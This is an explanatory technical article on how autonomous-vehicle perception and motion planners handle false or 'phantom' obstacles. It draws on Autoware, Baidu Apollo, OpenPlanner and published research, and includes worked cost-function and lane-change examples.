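# How self-driving cars respond to obstacles that are not there: lane changes, braking and forced manoeuvres

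## Detections, planners and phantom obstacles

A self-driving car uses software to steer, accelerate and brake in place of a human driver. The software uses data from cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, to build a list of the things around the car, such as other vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians or a box in the road. A part of the software called the planner uses this list, a map and the route to choose the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. Planners commonly compare candidate paths with a cost function, which adds up weighted penalties for things like hard braking or passing too close to an object, and choose the path with the lowest total.

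Sometimes the list of detected objects includes one that does not exist. The car may brake for it, which is called phantom braking, or it may stop completely or change lane to avoid it. These are all forced manoeuvres, because the car would not have made them without the false entry. How much harm a false entry can do depends partly on the planner, but also on where the entry came from and how long it stays on the list, which both depend on what happens before the planner runs.

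### From sensor to steering

In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) divide the usual driving software into perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception is easiest to follow in Autoware, an open-source driving system with public documentation. Its *Perception component reference implementation design* describes version 2.0.0. Suppose a delivery van has stopped ahead in the car's lane.

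Laser pulses bounce off the van, and the lidar turns the returns into a cloud of points. A neural network searches this cloud for vehicles, pedestrians and other road users, and outputs a position, shape, class and score for the van. By default, the software discards anything this network scores below 0.35. A cruder method runs alongside the network, removing the ground points and grouping neighbouring points among the rest into clusters. It can detect an object in the lane without identifying it. Other configurations add camera and radar detectors.

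The same van may now appear in several sets of detections at once. Combining these detections is called sensor fusion, and in Autoware the tracker does much of it. The tracker accepts up to twelve streams of detections and keeps a track for each object, a record that links its detections over time. Settings for each stream determine whether it can start a new track and whether the tracker relies on its values for an object's size, class, orientation and probability of existence. The clustering stream, for instance, can start a track, but the tracker does not rely on its values for size or orientation. The tracker estimates each object's velocity from the linked detections and publishes its tracks ten times a second.

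Next, Autoware's default prediction module uses the map's lanes to estimate where each tracked object is likely to go. The planner then produces a trajectory, which in Autoware is a sequence of points in space, each with a speed, and the controller turns those points into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Some newer systems, known as end-to-end driving systems, replace most of this chain with one neural network that plans a path from sensor data. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones, excludes these systems and assumes the modular chain. Much of the literature on false obstacles does the same, so its findings may not apply to end-to-end cars.

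### What the planner receives

For each recognised object, Autoware's public interface lists an identifier, a class with a confidence level, the position and motion with predicted paths, and the shape. It also lists an existence probability, the estimated chance that the object is really there. A sensor may itself supply such an estimate. In ROS, a widely used set of robotics software, the message format for one Continental car radar (*ContinentalArs548Object*) has fields for an existence probability from 0 to 100, a separate percentage for each of eight classes, and the likely error in the object's position.

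The system therefore often has a number for its doubt about a detection and a place to store it, but this information can still be lost before it reaches the planner. One cause is the use of thresholds. Detections that score 0.36 and 0.98 both pass a threshold of 0.35, and they are treated the same from then on unless a later module uses the scores. Thresholds also differ between sensors. Autoware's designers planned a high threshold for camera-only detection to reduce the effect of false positives, but version 2.0.0 does not apply it, and its camera detector keeps objects with scores as low as 0.2.

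Later modules lose more of the information about uncertainty. According to Shah and colleagues, most programs that predict the paths of other road users ignore uncertainty from earlier stages, and most automated vehicles operate without capturing it. Taş and Stiller (2020) had made a similar criticism of planners in *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving*, writing that planners "consider all objects alike" and drive overcautiously as a result. If so, the existence probability may well reach the planner but go unused. Both criticisms concern published research, though, and companies that run driverless cars disclose little about what their planners do with this probability.

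Shah and colleagues also tried to measure how the loss affects driving. They ran the same planner with two prediction models that shared a common core, only one of which could use the probabilities for an object's class. On recordings that contained those probabilities, that model's average error over three seconds was 0.63 metres, against 0.72 for the other, counting only the closest of each model's five predictions. In one driving scene they illustrate, the planner swerved aggressively to avoid badly calibrated predictions from the model that could not use class probabilities, but kept smoothly to its lane with the other model. The driving benchmark did not include class probabilities, so the model that could use them lost its main advantage there, and the comparison is weaker than it looks. It also concerns uncertainty about what an object is, rather than whether the object exists. Planners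 that take existence probability as an input are still a specialised line of research.

The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes several ways to keep the detector's uncertainty from being lost before prediction. Researchers pass the detector's internal features straight to the prediction module, remove or bypass modules such as the tracker, or give the prediction module explicit probabilities.

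### What counts as a phantom obstacle

From here on, a phantom obstacle means an object that the planner's list places within the sensors' view, at a spot where there is nothing. The definition covers both accidental errors and deception because the entry in the list can look the same either way.

The opposite error is to miss a real object, which either never reaches the planner or drops off its list. Papais et al. (2026), in *BeyondSight*, give an example from end-to-end driving. A car disappeared behind another vehicle, the system SparseDrive dropped it once no sensor data supported it, and the planned path then crossed the route that the hidden car went on to take. Their own system kept a record of the hidden car and left more room. Reducing this error tends to increase the other, since software that keeps objects without fresh evidence will also keep false ones. Taş and Stiller note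 that sensor fusion produces false objects more often than it loses real ones, in order to avoid severe consequences, since failing to report a pedestrian is usually worse than reporting one who isn't there.

Detecting a real object in the wrong place is a different fault from detecting a phantom. If the software puts a parked car half a metre too far into the lane, the planner may brake as it would for a phantom, but ignoring the car would be a mistake because it is really there. A borderline case occurs when a radar signal travels under one car and along the road surface, revealing a second car hidden in front of the first. The reflection is indirect, but the position it gives is almost exactly right.

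A car may also react to something real but harmless. Autoware's *Perception component design* lists grass, water splashes, smoke and vapour, newspapers and plastic bags as things the software should not mark as obstacles to avoid. It classes cardboard and wood on the road as debris that the software should recognise. When a car brakes for a cloud of steam, the sensors have measured something real, but the software has wrongly treated it as an obstacle. Passengers will find this hard to distinguish from braking for a phantom, so reports of phantom braking are difficult to sort by cause.

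The last kind is the hypothetical object, a road user that the planner adds because someone might be hidden where the sensors cannot detect them, for instance behind a parked lorry at a junction. This makes the car approach slowly enough to stop if someone does appear. Taş and Stiller use "hypothetical" for objects at the edge of the visible field and "phantom" for a detection suspected of not being a real object. They point out that Hubmann and colleagues, in a 2019 paper on planning around blocked views, had used "phantom object" for the hypothetical kind. *Learning Occlusion-aware Decision-making from Agent Interaction via Active Perception* (2024), a paper about hidden road users, still mixes the terms, using "hypothetical objects" in one sentence and "phantom vehicles" in the next. A reader who searches the literature for phantoms will therefore find many papers in which slowing down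 is the correct response.

Radar and lidar engineers mostly say "ghost", and they usually mean the false sensor return itself, which may or may not become an object on the planner's list.

### Where phantom obstacles come from

Radar produces ghosts because of its wavelength. A typical car radar uses waves about four millimetres long, far longer than those of light, so a plastered wall, a guard rail or the side of a parked car can reflect them like a mirror. A signal may bounce off a wall, then off a cyclist, and then return to the sensor. Because this path is longer than the direct one, the radar detects a second cyclist in the same direction as the real one but farther away.

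In *The Radar Ghost Dataset*, Kraus, Scheiner and colleagues (2021) measured how often radar ghosts mislead a detector. They parked a test car with two radars in its front bumper and had a pedestrian or cyclist move away along a reflective surface and come back. The surfaces included building and garden walls, parked cars, a kerb and a guard rail. The team labelled 111 recordings by hand, 71 minutes in total, and marked about 100,000 radar points as ghosts and about 600,000 as coming from real objects.

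To see how ghosts affect an unprepared system, the researchers trained two kinds of detector without ghost labels and examined the causes of their false detections. Their summary attributes 40 to 60 per cent to ghosts, while their breakdown by cause adds up to about 36 to 59 per cent, depending on the detector and on whether it had to tell pedestrians from cyclists. The rest came mostly from background clutter and, where the detector had to separate the two, from confusing pedestrians with cyclists.

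These percentages describe only false detections and don't measure how often they occur. The share should be lower on an open road, because the team chose scenes where reflections occur and kept the car still to make the reflections last longer.

The share of false positives attributed to ghosts depends on how they are counted. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Ghost Images in Automotive Radar* (Kraus, Scheiner and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis of largely the same recordings, found that ghosts made up only 603 of 7,668 false positives, or 7.9 per cent. It counted single radar points, whereas the later study counted whole objects. It also labelled only one type of ghost and left out the type found in 2021 to cause the most trouble. In the same 2020 paper, when a network that distinguished pedestrians from cyclists was also trained on labelled ghosts, its false positives from ghosts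 fell from 1,268 to 658.

Glass has a similar effect on lidar. Part of a laser pulse reflects off a shop window, strikes a person on the pavement and returns by the same route, so the sensor places a person behind the glass. Ikeda, Hara and colleagues warn in *Ghost-FWL* (2026) that newer, more sensitive lidars make this more common because they also pick up weak indirect returns. The researchers recorded 102 frames near glass-walled pavements, building entrances and similar places, and ran a standard detector on them. With ordinary signal processing, the detector classified 68 to 76 per cent of the ghosts as pedestrians.

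The figure was 1.3 per cent after filtering by the full shape of each returning pulse. The test was small. The filter also needs raw data that commercial lidars normally discard, so the team had to tap into the sensor's internal electronics. Other researchers have put mirrors in front of a moving car, and those trials count as driving experiments.

Cameras have a different weakness, since a picture of a pedestrian has much the same outline and colours as a real one. In 2020, Ben Nassi and colleagues reported testing this on a Tesla Model X, whose human driver remains responsible even when driver assistance is on. With the assistance on, the car slowed from 18 to 14 miles per hour for a projected image of a pedestrian and stopped for a stop sign shown on a screen. The car also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could in principle have shown that the pedestrian had no depth. The researchers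 concluded that such systems give the camera priority because missing a real person could be fatal.

As a remedy, the researchers trained four small networks to check a detected road sign's lighting, surface, depth and surroundings, and a fifth to combine their outputs. The combined system caught 99.4 per cent of the fake signs at a setting that raised no false alarms in their test. The test covered only signs, so it does not show whether the system would have caught the projected pedestrian.

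Someone can also create phantom obstacles deliberately by directing light or radio waves at a sensor so that it registers returns from objects that are not there. Zhang and colleagues report that creating false lidar objects is feasible against certain hardware, but that creating one very close to the car remains difficult with modern sensors and robust detectors. They add that a successful attack on a sensor, or even on a detector, does not show that the car will do anything dangerous, because the error still has to persist through sensor fusion and every later module.

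Finally, a false report can come from outside the car. In collaborative perception, some experimental vehicles share what their sensors detect by radio, so a car can learn about objects that its own sensors cannot reach. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) shows that fabricated data sent this way can make the receiving car behave unsafely. The attack alters the reported positions of objects, and many of its effects therefore involve real objects in the wrong place.

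### One false frame and a lasting false track

Sensors deliver data in frames, often ten or more a second, and a detector that works on each frame separately makes many brief mistakes. Kraus and colleagues (2020) give an example in which their network labelled a ghost correctly in one frame, mistook it for a real object in the next, and labelled it correctly again in the third. They suggest that a tracker could suppress such errors.

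Trackers wait for repeated detections before they confirm an object. MathWorks' *Joint Probabilistic Data Association Multi Object Tracker* describes software in which a new track starts as tentative, becomes confirmed once enough detections match it, and is deleted if the detections stop. The lidar maker Blickfeld describes a version that uses probabilities. Each matching detection raises the probability that the tracked object exists, and a run of updates without one lowers it. The track is removed when that probability falls below a minimum.

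By default, Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* does not publish tentative objects, so a phantom that is detected only once should not reach the planner by this route. An earlier version of the tracker required three measurements before it counted a pedestrian or bicycle as confident.

Waiting for repeated detections delays the car's response to real obstacles. If detections arrive ten times a second, the third comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers nearly three metres in that time. That distance matters when a child steps into the road, so it limits how long a designer can make the tracker wait. Some trackers skip the wait in certain cases. The MathWorks software, for example, confirms a track immediately if the detection already has a known class.

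Once a phantom has a confirmed track, the tracker can keep that track unbroken even if the detector reports the phantom in only some frames, because the software bridges the gaps as it would for a real cyclist passing behind a lamp post. The track can also outlast the false detections that caused it. Autoware's default lifetime for a track is one second, during which the same car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 14 metres. While the track lasts, the prediction module gives the phantom a future path, and the phantom is still on the planner's list of objects each time it replans. Zhang and colleagues grade sensor errors by continuity, from those that work in a single frame to those that recur reliably in every frame, and treat tracking as a step that can turn a patchy error into a continuous one.

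Even brief phantoms can cause problems. Taş and Stiller argue that an ordinary planner will brake for a doubtful object close to the car, or swerve on a road with several lanes, however low the object's existence probability. Such objects typically vanish in less than half a second, and the planner then abandons the manoeuvre it has just begun. Their paper includes no road measurements of this effect, but the mechanism is plausible wherever a tracker confirms objects quickly.

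Autoware's planner receives the tracked objects and, separately, the raw obstacle points left after the software has removed the ground. These points have no class, history or existence probability. They protect the car against real things that no detector recognises, such as an odd piece of debris, but because they bypass the tracker, a cluster of false points can also reach the planner.

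## How a cost function weighs an obstacle in the lane

Once an object has a confirmed track, the planner has to find a way past it or stop behind it. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) is one of the fullest public accounts of how a working planner does this. It describes software from Apollo, the open-source driving platform developed by the Chinese technology company Baidu. By May 2018, the software had driven Apollo cars for 3,380 hours and about 68,000 kilometres. The paper gives the formulas for scoring a path, and at least one later study of false radar obstacles uses them as its model of how a car reacts.

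### Coordinates that follow the lane

Ordinary x and y coordinates are awkward on a bend because the direction that counts as "ahead" keeps changing. Many planners instead use a Frenet frame, which measures positions relative to a smooth reference line, usually the centre of the lane. Each position has two coordinates, the distance s along the line and the sideways offset l from it. If offsets to the left are positive, a van 60 metres along the lane and 1.2 metres to the right of its centre is at s = 60, l = −1.2, whether the road is straight or curved. A path is then a function, l = f(s), that gives the car's offset at each distance, so a path down the middle of the lane is f(s) = 0.

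The reference line needs some preparation because any roughness in it carries over into the planned path. *Optimal Vehicle Path Planning Using Quadratic Optimization for Baidu Apollo Open Platform* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes software that moves the map's points slightly to make the line straighter while keeping it inside the lane.

Working in this frame also saves a lot of computing. The EM planner chooses a path first and a speed second, and repeats the two steps as needed. With n obstacles, M candidate paths and N candidate speed profiles, the work grows in proportion to n × (M + N). For one obstacle and a hundred candidates of each kind, the planner makes 200 evaluations, compared with 10,000 if it scored every combination of path and speed. A full planning cycle takes less than 100 milliseconds on average.

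The drawback is that the path step has to assume a speed. To estimate where the car will meet a slow or oncoming vehicle, the planner reuses the speeds from its previous cycle. It leaves fast traffic out of the path step and handles it by adjusting speed and changing lanes. A stationary object is the easiest case to follow because its s and l stay the same, so the planner doesn't need to make this estimate.

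### The three terms of the path cost

The EM planner lays out rows of sample points across the road ahead, covering at least eight seconds of driving or 200 metres. It joins the points in neighbouring rows with smooth curves, and any chain of curves from the car to the last row is a candidate path. The planner scores each curve and then uses dynamic programming, a method that finds the cheapest chain without listing them all. The score is a sum:

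path cost = smoothness cost + obstacle cost + guidance cost

The smoothness cost penalises steering. For a path f(s), it is

w₁ ∫ f′(s)² ds + w₂ ∫ f″(s)² ds + w₃ ∫ f‴(s)² ds

Here f′ reflects how much the car's heading differs from the lane's, f″ how sharply the path curves, and f‴ how abruptly that curvature changes. The three w's are weights that engineers can tune.

The guidance cost is ∫ (f(s) − g(s))² ds, where g(s) is the line the car would follow on an empty road, generally the lane's centre. Because the formula squares the difference, a path one metre off the line has four times the guidance cost of a path half a metre off it. Any part of a path that leaves the road adds a high penalty.

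For the obstacle cost, the planner checks each curve at a series of fixed distances along the road. At each one it measures the gap between a box around the car and a box around the obstacle, and applies one of three rules:

| Gap between the car and the obstacle | Obstacle cost |
|---|---|
| Wider than the nudge range | Zero |
| Between the safety buffer and the nudge range | A penalty that rises as the gap shrinks |
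| Narrower than the safety buffer | A very large collision cost |

Fan and colleagues do not give values for the weights, the buffer or the nudge range, and they note that the nudge range can vary with the situation. The collision cost is meant to identify paths the car cannot take, but it is a large number rather than an outright ban. If every candidate path hits the obstacle, one of them still has the lowest total cost, so the planner also needs a way to stop the car.

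After this rough search, a second step smooths the chosen path. Its formula rewards smoothness and closeness to the rough path, but it has no obstacle term. In this step, the obstacle only limits how far the path can move sideways. The rough search, which includes the obstacle's penalty, has already determined whether the car passes on the left or the right.

### The gap that the formula measures

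In the formula, "distance to the obstacle" means how close the car would come to the obstacle if it followed a particular candidate path, not the distance from the car's bumper to the obstacle. A path that passes a stalled car with half a metre to spare gets the same obstacle penalty whether the stalled car is 40 or 140 metres away. A stalled car directly ahead adds nothing to the cost of a path that swings well clear of it.

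The distance ahead still affects the cost through the smoothness term. If the car has to move a fixed amount sideways over a length of road L, always with the same shape of curve, the integral of f′² is proportional to 1/L, that of f″² to 1/L³, and that of f‴² to 1/L⁵. Halving L therefore multiplies these three parts of the cost by 2, 8 and 32. This means that a late detection makes the cost of steering around an obstacle much higher, even though the obstacle penalty has not changed.

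A longer obstacle also adds a larger total penalty, because the planner checks the gap at evenly spaced points along the path. A lorry adds a penalty at more of these points than a motorcycle does, even if the car would pass both with the same clearance.

### A worked example with a stalled car

For example, a real car has broken down half on the shoulder of a road with two lanes in the same direction. The lane is 3.5 metres wide, and the stalled car blocks the right-hand 1.15 metres of it, which leaves 2.35 metres free. The approaching self-driving car is 1.9 metres wide. It can move 0.8 metres to the left before its side reaches the lane marking, and it would then pass the stalled car with a gap of 0.45 metres.

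All the numbers in the scoring are invented. The safety buffer is 0.3 metres and the nudge range is 1.3 metres. The obstacle cost is 1,000 if the gap is smaller than the buffer. If the gap is between 0.3 and 1.3 metres, the cost is 40 points for each metre it falls short of 1.3. The guidance cost is four times the square of the offset. To keep the sums short, the obstacle and guidance costs are calculated only at the point right beside the stalled car. The smoothness costs are assumed, with a longer stretch of road for the lane change.

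| Candidate path | Smoothness | Obstacle | Guidance | Total | Total if the stalled car sticks out 20 cm more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the middle of the lane | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Nudge 0.8 m to the left | 2 | 34 | 2.6 | 38.6 | 1,004.6 |
| Change lane, 3.5 m to the left | 8 | 0 | 49 | 57 | 57 |

Staying in the middle would cause a collision. The nudge has the best score, 38.6 points, even though it brings the car uncomfortably close to the stalled one, because a lane change would take the car so far from its guidance line.

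If the stalled car sticks out another 20 centimetres, about the width of a wing mirror, the gap shrinks to 0.25 metres, which is inside the buffer, and the planner chooses the lane change. The switch is abrupt because the nudge would score 44.6 and still be chosen with 15 extra centimetres, but one centimetre more would add the full collision cost. The planner also changes lanes if the stalled car has not changed but the detector has drawn its box 20 centimetres too wide.

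Two planners with the same formula and the same list of objects can choose different manoeuvres if their weights differ. If the guidance weight were two instead of four, for example, the lane change would score 32.5 and the nudge 37.3, so the car would change lane even for the narrower obstacle.

The example simplifies the EM planner by measuring all three paths from the centre of the current lane. The EM planner finds the best path for each lane separately, then chooses between lanes. The car could also stop behind the stalled car, but that is a choice of speed rather than path. It can enter the neighbouring lane only if that lane is clear.

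Nothing in the table depends on the detector's confidence that the object is real, because the obstacle formula uses only the gap to the object. Moving the edge of the object's box by a few centimetres can therefore change the sum. Confidence could affect the sum only earlier, if another module removed the object or changed the size or position of its box.

### OpenPlanner and its five terms

OpenPlanner is another open-source planner that sets up the choice differently. Darweesh, Takeuchi and colleagues introduced it in *Open Source Integrated Planner for Autonomous Navigation in Highly Dynamic Environments* (2017), tested it in simulation and on a robot with car-like steering, and built it into Autoware. A European shuttle programme uses version 2.5 on real roads, according to *Analysing Adversarial Threats to Rule-Based Local-Planning Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (Roberts, Malayjerdi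 and colleagues, 2023).

OpenPlanner draws a set of whole tracks, called rollouts, parallel to the main route, rather than assembling paths from a grid of points as the EM planner does. It scores each rollout as a weighted sum of five costs and follows the one with the lowest total. One cost keeps the car near the central track, and another discourages it from jumping between rollouts. Two more cover lengthwise and sideways collisions. The fifth covers visibility and comes from research on moving the car sideways in its lane to see past things that block its view.

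The EM planner's path formula has no equivalent to the cost of switching rollouts. This cost should make the car less likely to swerve when the other costs change only briefly, but also slower to leave a track that has just become a bad choice. The five costs don't include detector confidence either.

Roberts and colleagues tested how sensitive this sum is to bad data. In a simulation, the self-driving car had to overtake a vehicle that started 25 metres ahead and moved at three metres per second. The simulator gave the planner object data directly, bypassing the sensors and detectors. With correct data, the car completed the manoeuvre safely in 51.6 per cent of 300 runs. They then gave the planner a slightly wrong position for the car and ran each variant 100 times. An error of roughly 20 to 25 centimetres, either sideways or lengthwise, cut the success rate to 24 per cent, and no run succeeded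 with an error of about one metre.

The planner failed in almost half of the baseline runs, before anyone interfered with it. It braked hard in the passing lane in 19 per cent of these runs and in its own lane in another 6 per cent. Roberts and colleagues attribute this to an algorithm still in development. Their baseline figures for successes and failures add up to only about 90 per cent, so one of them may be a misprint. A misprint could affect the paper's most alarming comparison, a rise in collisions from 4.6 per cent in the baseline to 24 per cent with the small sideways error. The drop in successes is still large enough to be convincing.

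The researchers say small sideways errors made the costs of neighbouring rollouts fluctuate, so the car kept switching between them. Their counts offer little support for this. The car changed rollout an average of 7.1 times per run with correct data and 7.5 times with the small sideways error, and the number varied widely between runs in both cases. The average steering angle did rise, from 3.8 to 9 degrees. With larger sideways errors, the car switched less often and tended to get stuck in the passing lane. Lengthwise errors fit the explanation better, since the average number of changes rose to 9.1 with the smallest error and 11.3 with the largest.

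The study is only indirect evidence about phantom obstacles, because Roberts and colleagues altered the car's estimate of its own position and added no obstacle. A position error shifts the car relative to the lane and everything around it at once, while a phantom adds one entry to a list of obstacles that may otherwise be correct. The results show that a weighted sum can turn a modest input error into a bad manoeuvre, at least in this planner and this task. Roberts and colleagues also report similar behaviour in a real shuttle, where someone had to make an emergency stop by hand, but they give no measurements from that incident.

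### How newer Apollo software treats obstacles

Baidu has since moved away from the obstacle penalty of 2018. In the planner that Zhang, Sun and colleagues describe, obstacles set the edges of a corridor, and the car must stay inside it. The software first uses a set of rules to select the lanes the car may use, based on traffic rules, the car's speed and heading, and the type and position of any obstacle in the way. It then works forward along the road in small steps. Where there is no obstacle, the corridor is as wide as the permitted lanes. At a stationary or slow obstacle, the software ranks the possible ways round and tries the widest first. If that way is blocked farther on, it goes back and tries another.

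A cost function chooses the path only after this step. It adds up penalties for distance from the lane centre and for sideways movement, much like the guidance and smoothness terms of the EM planner. An optional term draws the path towards the middle of the corridor, which gives more clearance from obstacles. In trials on more than 200 simulated scenes, the optimiser always found a path, taking 15 milliseconds on average. None of the reported trials tested false obstacles.

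In the stalled-car example, the corridor beside the obstacle would be the 2.35 metres of free lane. Subtracting the self-driving car's width would leave its centre 0.45 metres in which to move. No choice of weights could make the planner cut into the stalled car to reduce steering, which clearly improves safety. But with a hard limit, engineers can't give a doubtful object a smaller penalty, as they could in a weighted sum. The object either narrows the corridor or doesn't, unless another part of the software shrinks or removes it first.

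It is harder to establish how closely the latest Apollo release follows this design. A developer's unofficial walk-through of more recent code, *planning模块(11)*, describes the same general approach. The software subtracts half the car's width from each side of the available space and cuts off the boundary from the first point where the car no longer fits. The notes for Baidu Apollo's *Release 11.0*, the latest version they cover, list planning upgrades and a new ability to drive close alongside kerbs, but give no cost formula.

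*Lane Boundary and Vehicle Speed Based Nudge Decision* (Zhu, 2022), a patent application filed for Baidu, describes software that calculates a nudge space from the lane's layout and the car's current speed and width. The application is not evidence that any car uses the method.

### Autoware's rules and margins

Autoware's default way of steering around stopped objects relies mainly on rules rather than a weighted sum. *Avoidance module for static objects* lists the conditions an object must meet before the car will steer around it. The object must belong to a class the operator has selected, have stopped, and leave too little room beside the planned path. For vehicles, the software also checks whether the object looks parked or is waiting in traffic. It will never steer around a car that has stopped at a traffic light and does not appear to be parked.

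If an object passes these filters, the software plans a path with a fixed margin. Under the documented settings for cars, it stays at least 0.2 metres from a vehicle that has stopped temporarily and at least 0.7 metres from a parked one, in case someone opens a door. It adds up to 0.3 metres more, depending on the space available. Operators can change these values, and Autoware's tuning guide reduces the extra margin from 0.5 to 0.3 metres for a small vehicle.

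Under these rules, the response to the stalled car could depend on whether the software considers it parked. If we ignore the additional buffers that Autoware places around objects and along the road edge, the 0.45-metre gap would be enough for a vehicle that has stopped temporarily, but not for a parked one. If the stalled car counted as parked, the self-driving car would have to use part of the neighbouring lane. If its settings did not allow that, the avoidance module would do nothing, and a separate module would stop the car. The stopping module also uses sideways distance, comparing the object's distance from the planned trajectory with a set margin. It has a separate margin for objects of unknown class.

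The avoidance module accounts only for uncertainty about where an object is. When the estimated position is noisy, the software steadies the box around the object so that the planned path does not jump about. For false detections, the documentation recommends a manual mode in which an operator has to approve each avoidance manoeuvre. The mode applies to the whole module, so the operator also has to approve manoeuvres around well-supported objects. If an object requires avoidance, the car waits in front of it until the operator approves.

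In an earlier version of the software, detections outside the mapped area, many of them spurious, kept interrupting parking manoeuvres. The developers added a filter that deleted such objects before they reached the parking planner. Autoware.Auto's *off_map_obstacles_filter_nodes* calls this a temporary workaround and says the real solution would include a more robust planner, for example one that resumed parking after an obstacle disappeared. The filter cannot remove a phantom in the lane, because the lane is on the map.

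Version 2.0.0 also offers the Diffusion Planner, which is trained on driving data. Autoware's *Architecture 2.0* states that the rule-based planner remains the default, but operators can select the learned one when they start the software. According to Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture*, the learned planner also reads the list of tracked objects, so a phantom with a confirmed track can reach it. Its response to an object comes from training, and it has no hand-written obstacle penalty for an engineer to inspect.

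Scoring may return to Autoware in another form. The developers have written a selector that would compare complete trajectories from several planners, but version 2.0.0 does not yet run it. Autoware's *Detailed architectural interface* describes a safety gate that would first reject any trajectory that exceeded the vehicle's limits, crossed a prohibited boundary on the map, or failed the traffic light and crosswalk checks. A ranking step would then score the remaining trajectories by risk level, by which planner produced them and, optionally, by other quality measures.

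## When the planner slows down and when it changes lane

A planner has to score speeds as well as paths to compare stopping behind a stalled car, nudging around it and changing lane. The EM planner does this by working out a path and a speed for every lane the self-driving car could use.

### One plan for each lane

Fan and colleagues split planning into two levels. The lower level applies each candidate lane's traffic rules and finds the best path and speed for that lane. The upper level then compares these plans and picks one based on their costs, the car's current state, and safety and traffic rules.

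A planner could instead search all the lanes at once for the best path. Fan and colleagues avoided this because the search takes a lot of computation and because rules that differ between lanes are hard to fit into a single calculation. They also wanted the car to behave consistently from one planning cycle to the next, so that other drivers could tell what it was about to do.

Suppose the stalled car is fully in the right-hand lane, where a nudge won't clear it. The best plan for the right lane is to stop behind it, and the best plan for the left lane is to drive past. If the planner picks the left lane, the car makes a passive lane change, which means that an obstacle blocks the lane it would otherwise have kept to. A route-driven lane change is one the route requires, for example because the car can make a turn only from another lane. Errors in the list of objects can delay or prevent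 a route-driven change, but they can't create the need for one. They can create the need for a passive change, because that need comes entirely from the list.

Software also needs a rule for when a lane counts as blocked. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the rule in Apollo 5.0, which can also treat a passable lane as blocked. The rule adds a 0.4-metre buffer to the obstacle's edge and compares the remaining width with the car's width, 2.11 metres by default. When the stalled car stood half on the shoulder, it left 2.35 metres of lane free. The buffer would reduce that to 1.95 metres, enough for the 1.9-metre car in the example but not for Apollo's default car.

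### Slowing down on a graph of distance against time

Once it has a path, the EM planner chooses a speed on a graph with time on the horizontal axis and distance along the path on the vertical axis. A car driving at a steady 15 metres per second appears as a straight line that climbs 15 metres every second. The line flattens as the car slows and becomes horizontal when the car stops.

An obstacle appears on this graph only if its box overlaps the car's path, and it then covers a region that the line must not enter. A stalled car 60 metres ahead covers a horizontal band that starts at 60 metres and extends across the whole graph, so the line has to level off below it. A slower car ahead produces a rising band, and the line can follow underneath. Fan and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that cuts in 40 metres ahead, two seconds from now. Its region starts at the two-second mark, and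 the line can pass below it, so that the car gives way, or above it, so that the car gets there first.

Many lines avoid the forbidden regions, and the planner scores them with a second cost function:

speed cost = w₁ ∫ g(S′ − V_ref) dt + w₂ ∫ (S″)² dt + w₃ ∫ (S‴)² dt + w₄ C_obs(S)

S is the distance travelled, so S′ is the speed, S″ the acceleration and S‴ the jerk, which is how quickly the acceleration changes. V_ref is the target speed, which depends on the speed limit, the bends in the road and other traffic rules. The function g can penalise driving too fast differently from driving too slowly. The last term is a penalty based on the car's distance from each obstacle. As with the path, a second step then smooths the result, keeping speed, acceleration and jerk within fixed limits.

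Suppose the car is driving at its target of 15 metres per second and has to stop five metres short of the stalled car. It can do this by braking at a steady 2 m/s² for just over seven seconds. If g squares the difference in speed and the weights are all one, the lost speed adds about 700 points to the plan's score over the next eight seconds and the braking adds about 31, leaving aside jerk and closeness. A plan that changes lane without slowing scores zero on both terms.

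The lane change has a higher path cost, but Fan and colleagues don't publish their weights, so we can't tell which option has the lower total cost. However, a stationary car stays below its target speed for as long as it waits, which strongly favours moving to an open lane in a planner of this type. The choice therefore depends heavily on the rules that determine whether the lane is open.

The planner can also combine slowing with steering. In a case Fan and colleagues describe, the car and an oncoming vehicle are each travelling at 10 metres per second, and the planner first predicts that they will meet 40 metres ahead. It plans a nudge to the right there and a slowdown to 5 metres per second for the pass. At the lower speed they would meet at 30 metres, so the planner moves the nudge there and lets the car speed up again afterwards.

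### Checking the gap in the next lane

Before changing lane, the car must check that it won't force a following driver to brake hard. Fan and colleagues mention the safety rules for this but don't specify them. They warn that a simple rule, such as pausing the lane change whenever there is a vehicle behind, makes the car safer but leaves it stuck more often.

A lane-change model called MOBIL offers a more precise rule. Its name stands for "Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane Changes". Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, use it to simulate human drivers, but the same test could serve in a planner. MOBIL compares how hard each driver would accelerate or brake with and without the lane change. It takes those figures from a separate model of how drivers follow one another, such as the Intelligent Driver Model:

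acceleration = a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], where s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ the speed they would like, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and Δv the speed at which they are closing it. The gap they want, s*, consists of a minimum distance s₀, a time gap T and an allowance for closing speed. The maximum acceleration is a, and b is a comfortable braking rate. For a normal driver, Kesting and colleagues set s₀ at 2 metres, T at 1.5 seconds, a at 1.4 m/s² and b at 2 m/s².

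MOBIL's safety rule concerns the driver who would end up behind the car in the new lane:

ãₙ ≥ −b_safe

The term ãₙ is that driver's acceleration after the lane change, and b_safe is the hardest braking the rule allows, about 4 m/s². Because the driver model includes closing speed, the required gap changes sharply with the two vehicles' speeds. The gaps below come from the two formulas, for a normal driver already travelling at their desired speed.

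| Speed of the car changing lane | Speed of the follower | Smallest gap allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 15 m/s | 14.5 m |
| 15 m/s | 20 m/s | 36.6 m |
| Stationary | 20 m/s | 89.6 m |

A car that has stopped behind an obstacle therefore needs a much longer gap to change lane than one that is moving. This gives a planner another reason to change lane early.

The second rule asks whether the change is worthwhile. Treiber and Kesting (2010), in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, write it as:

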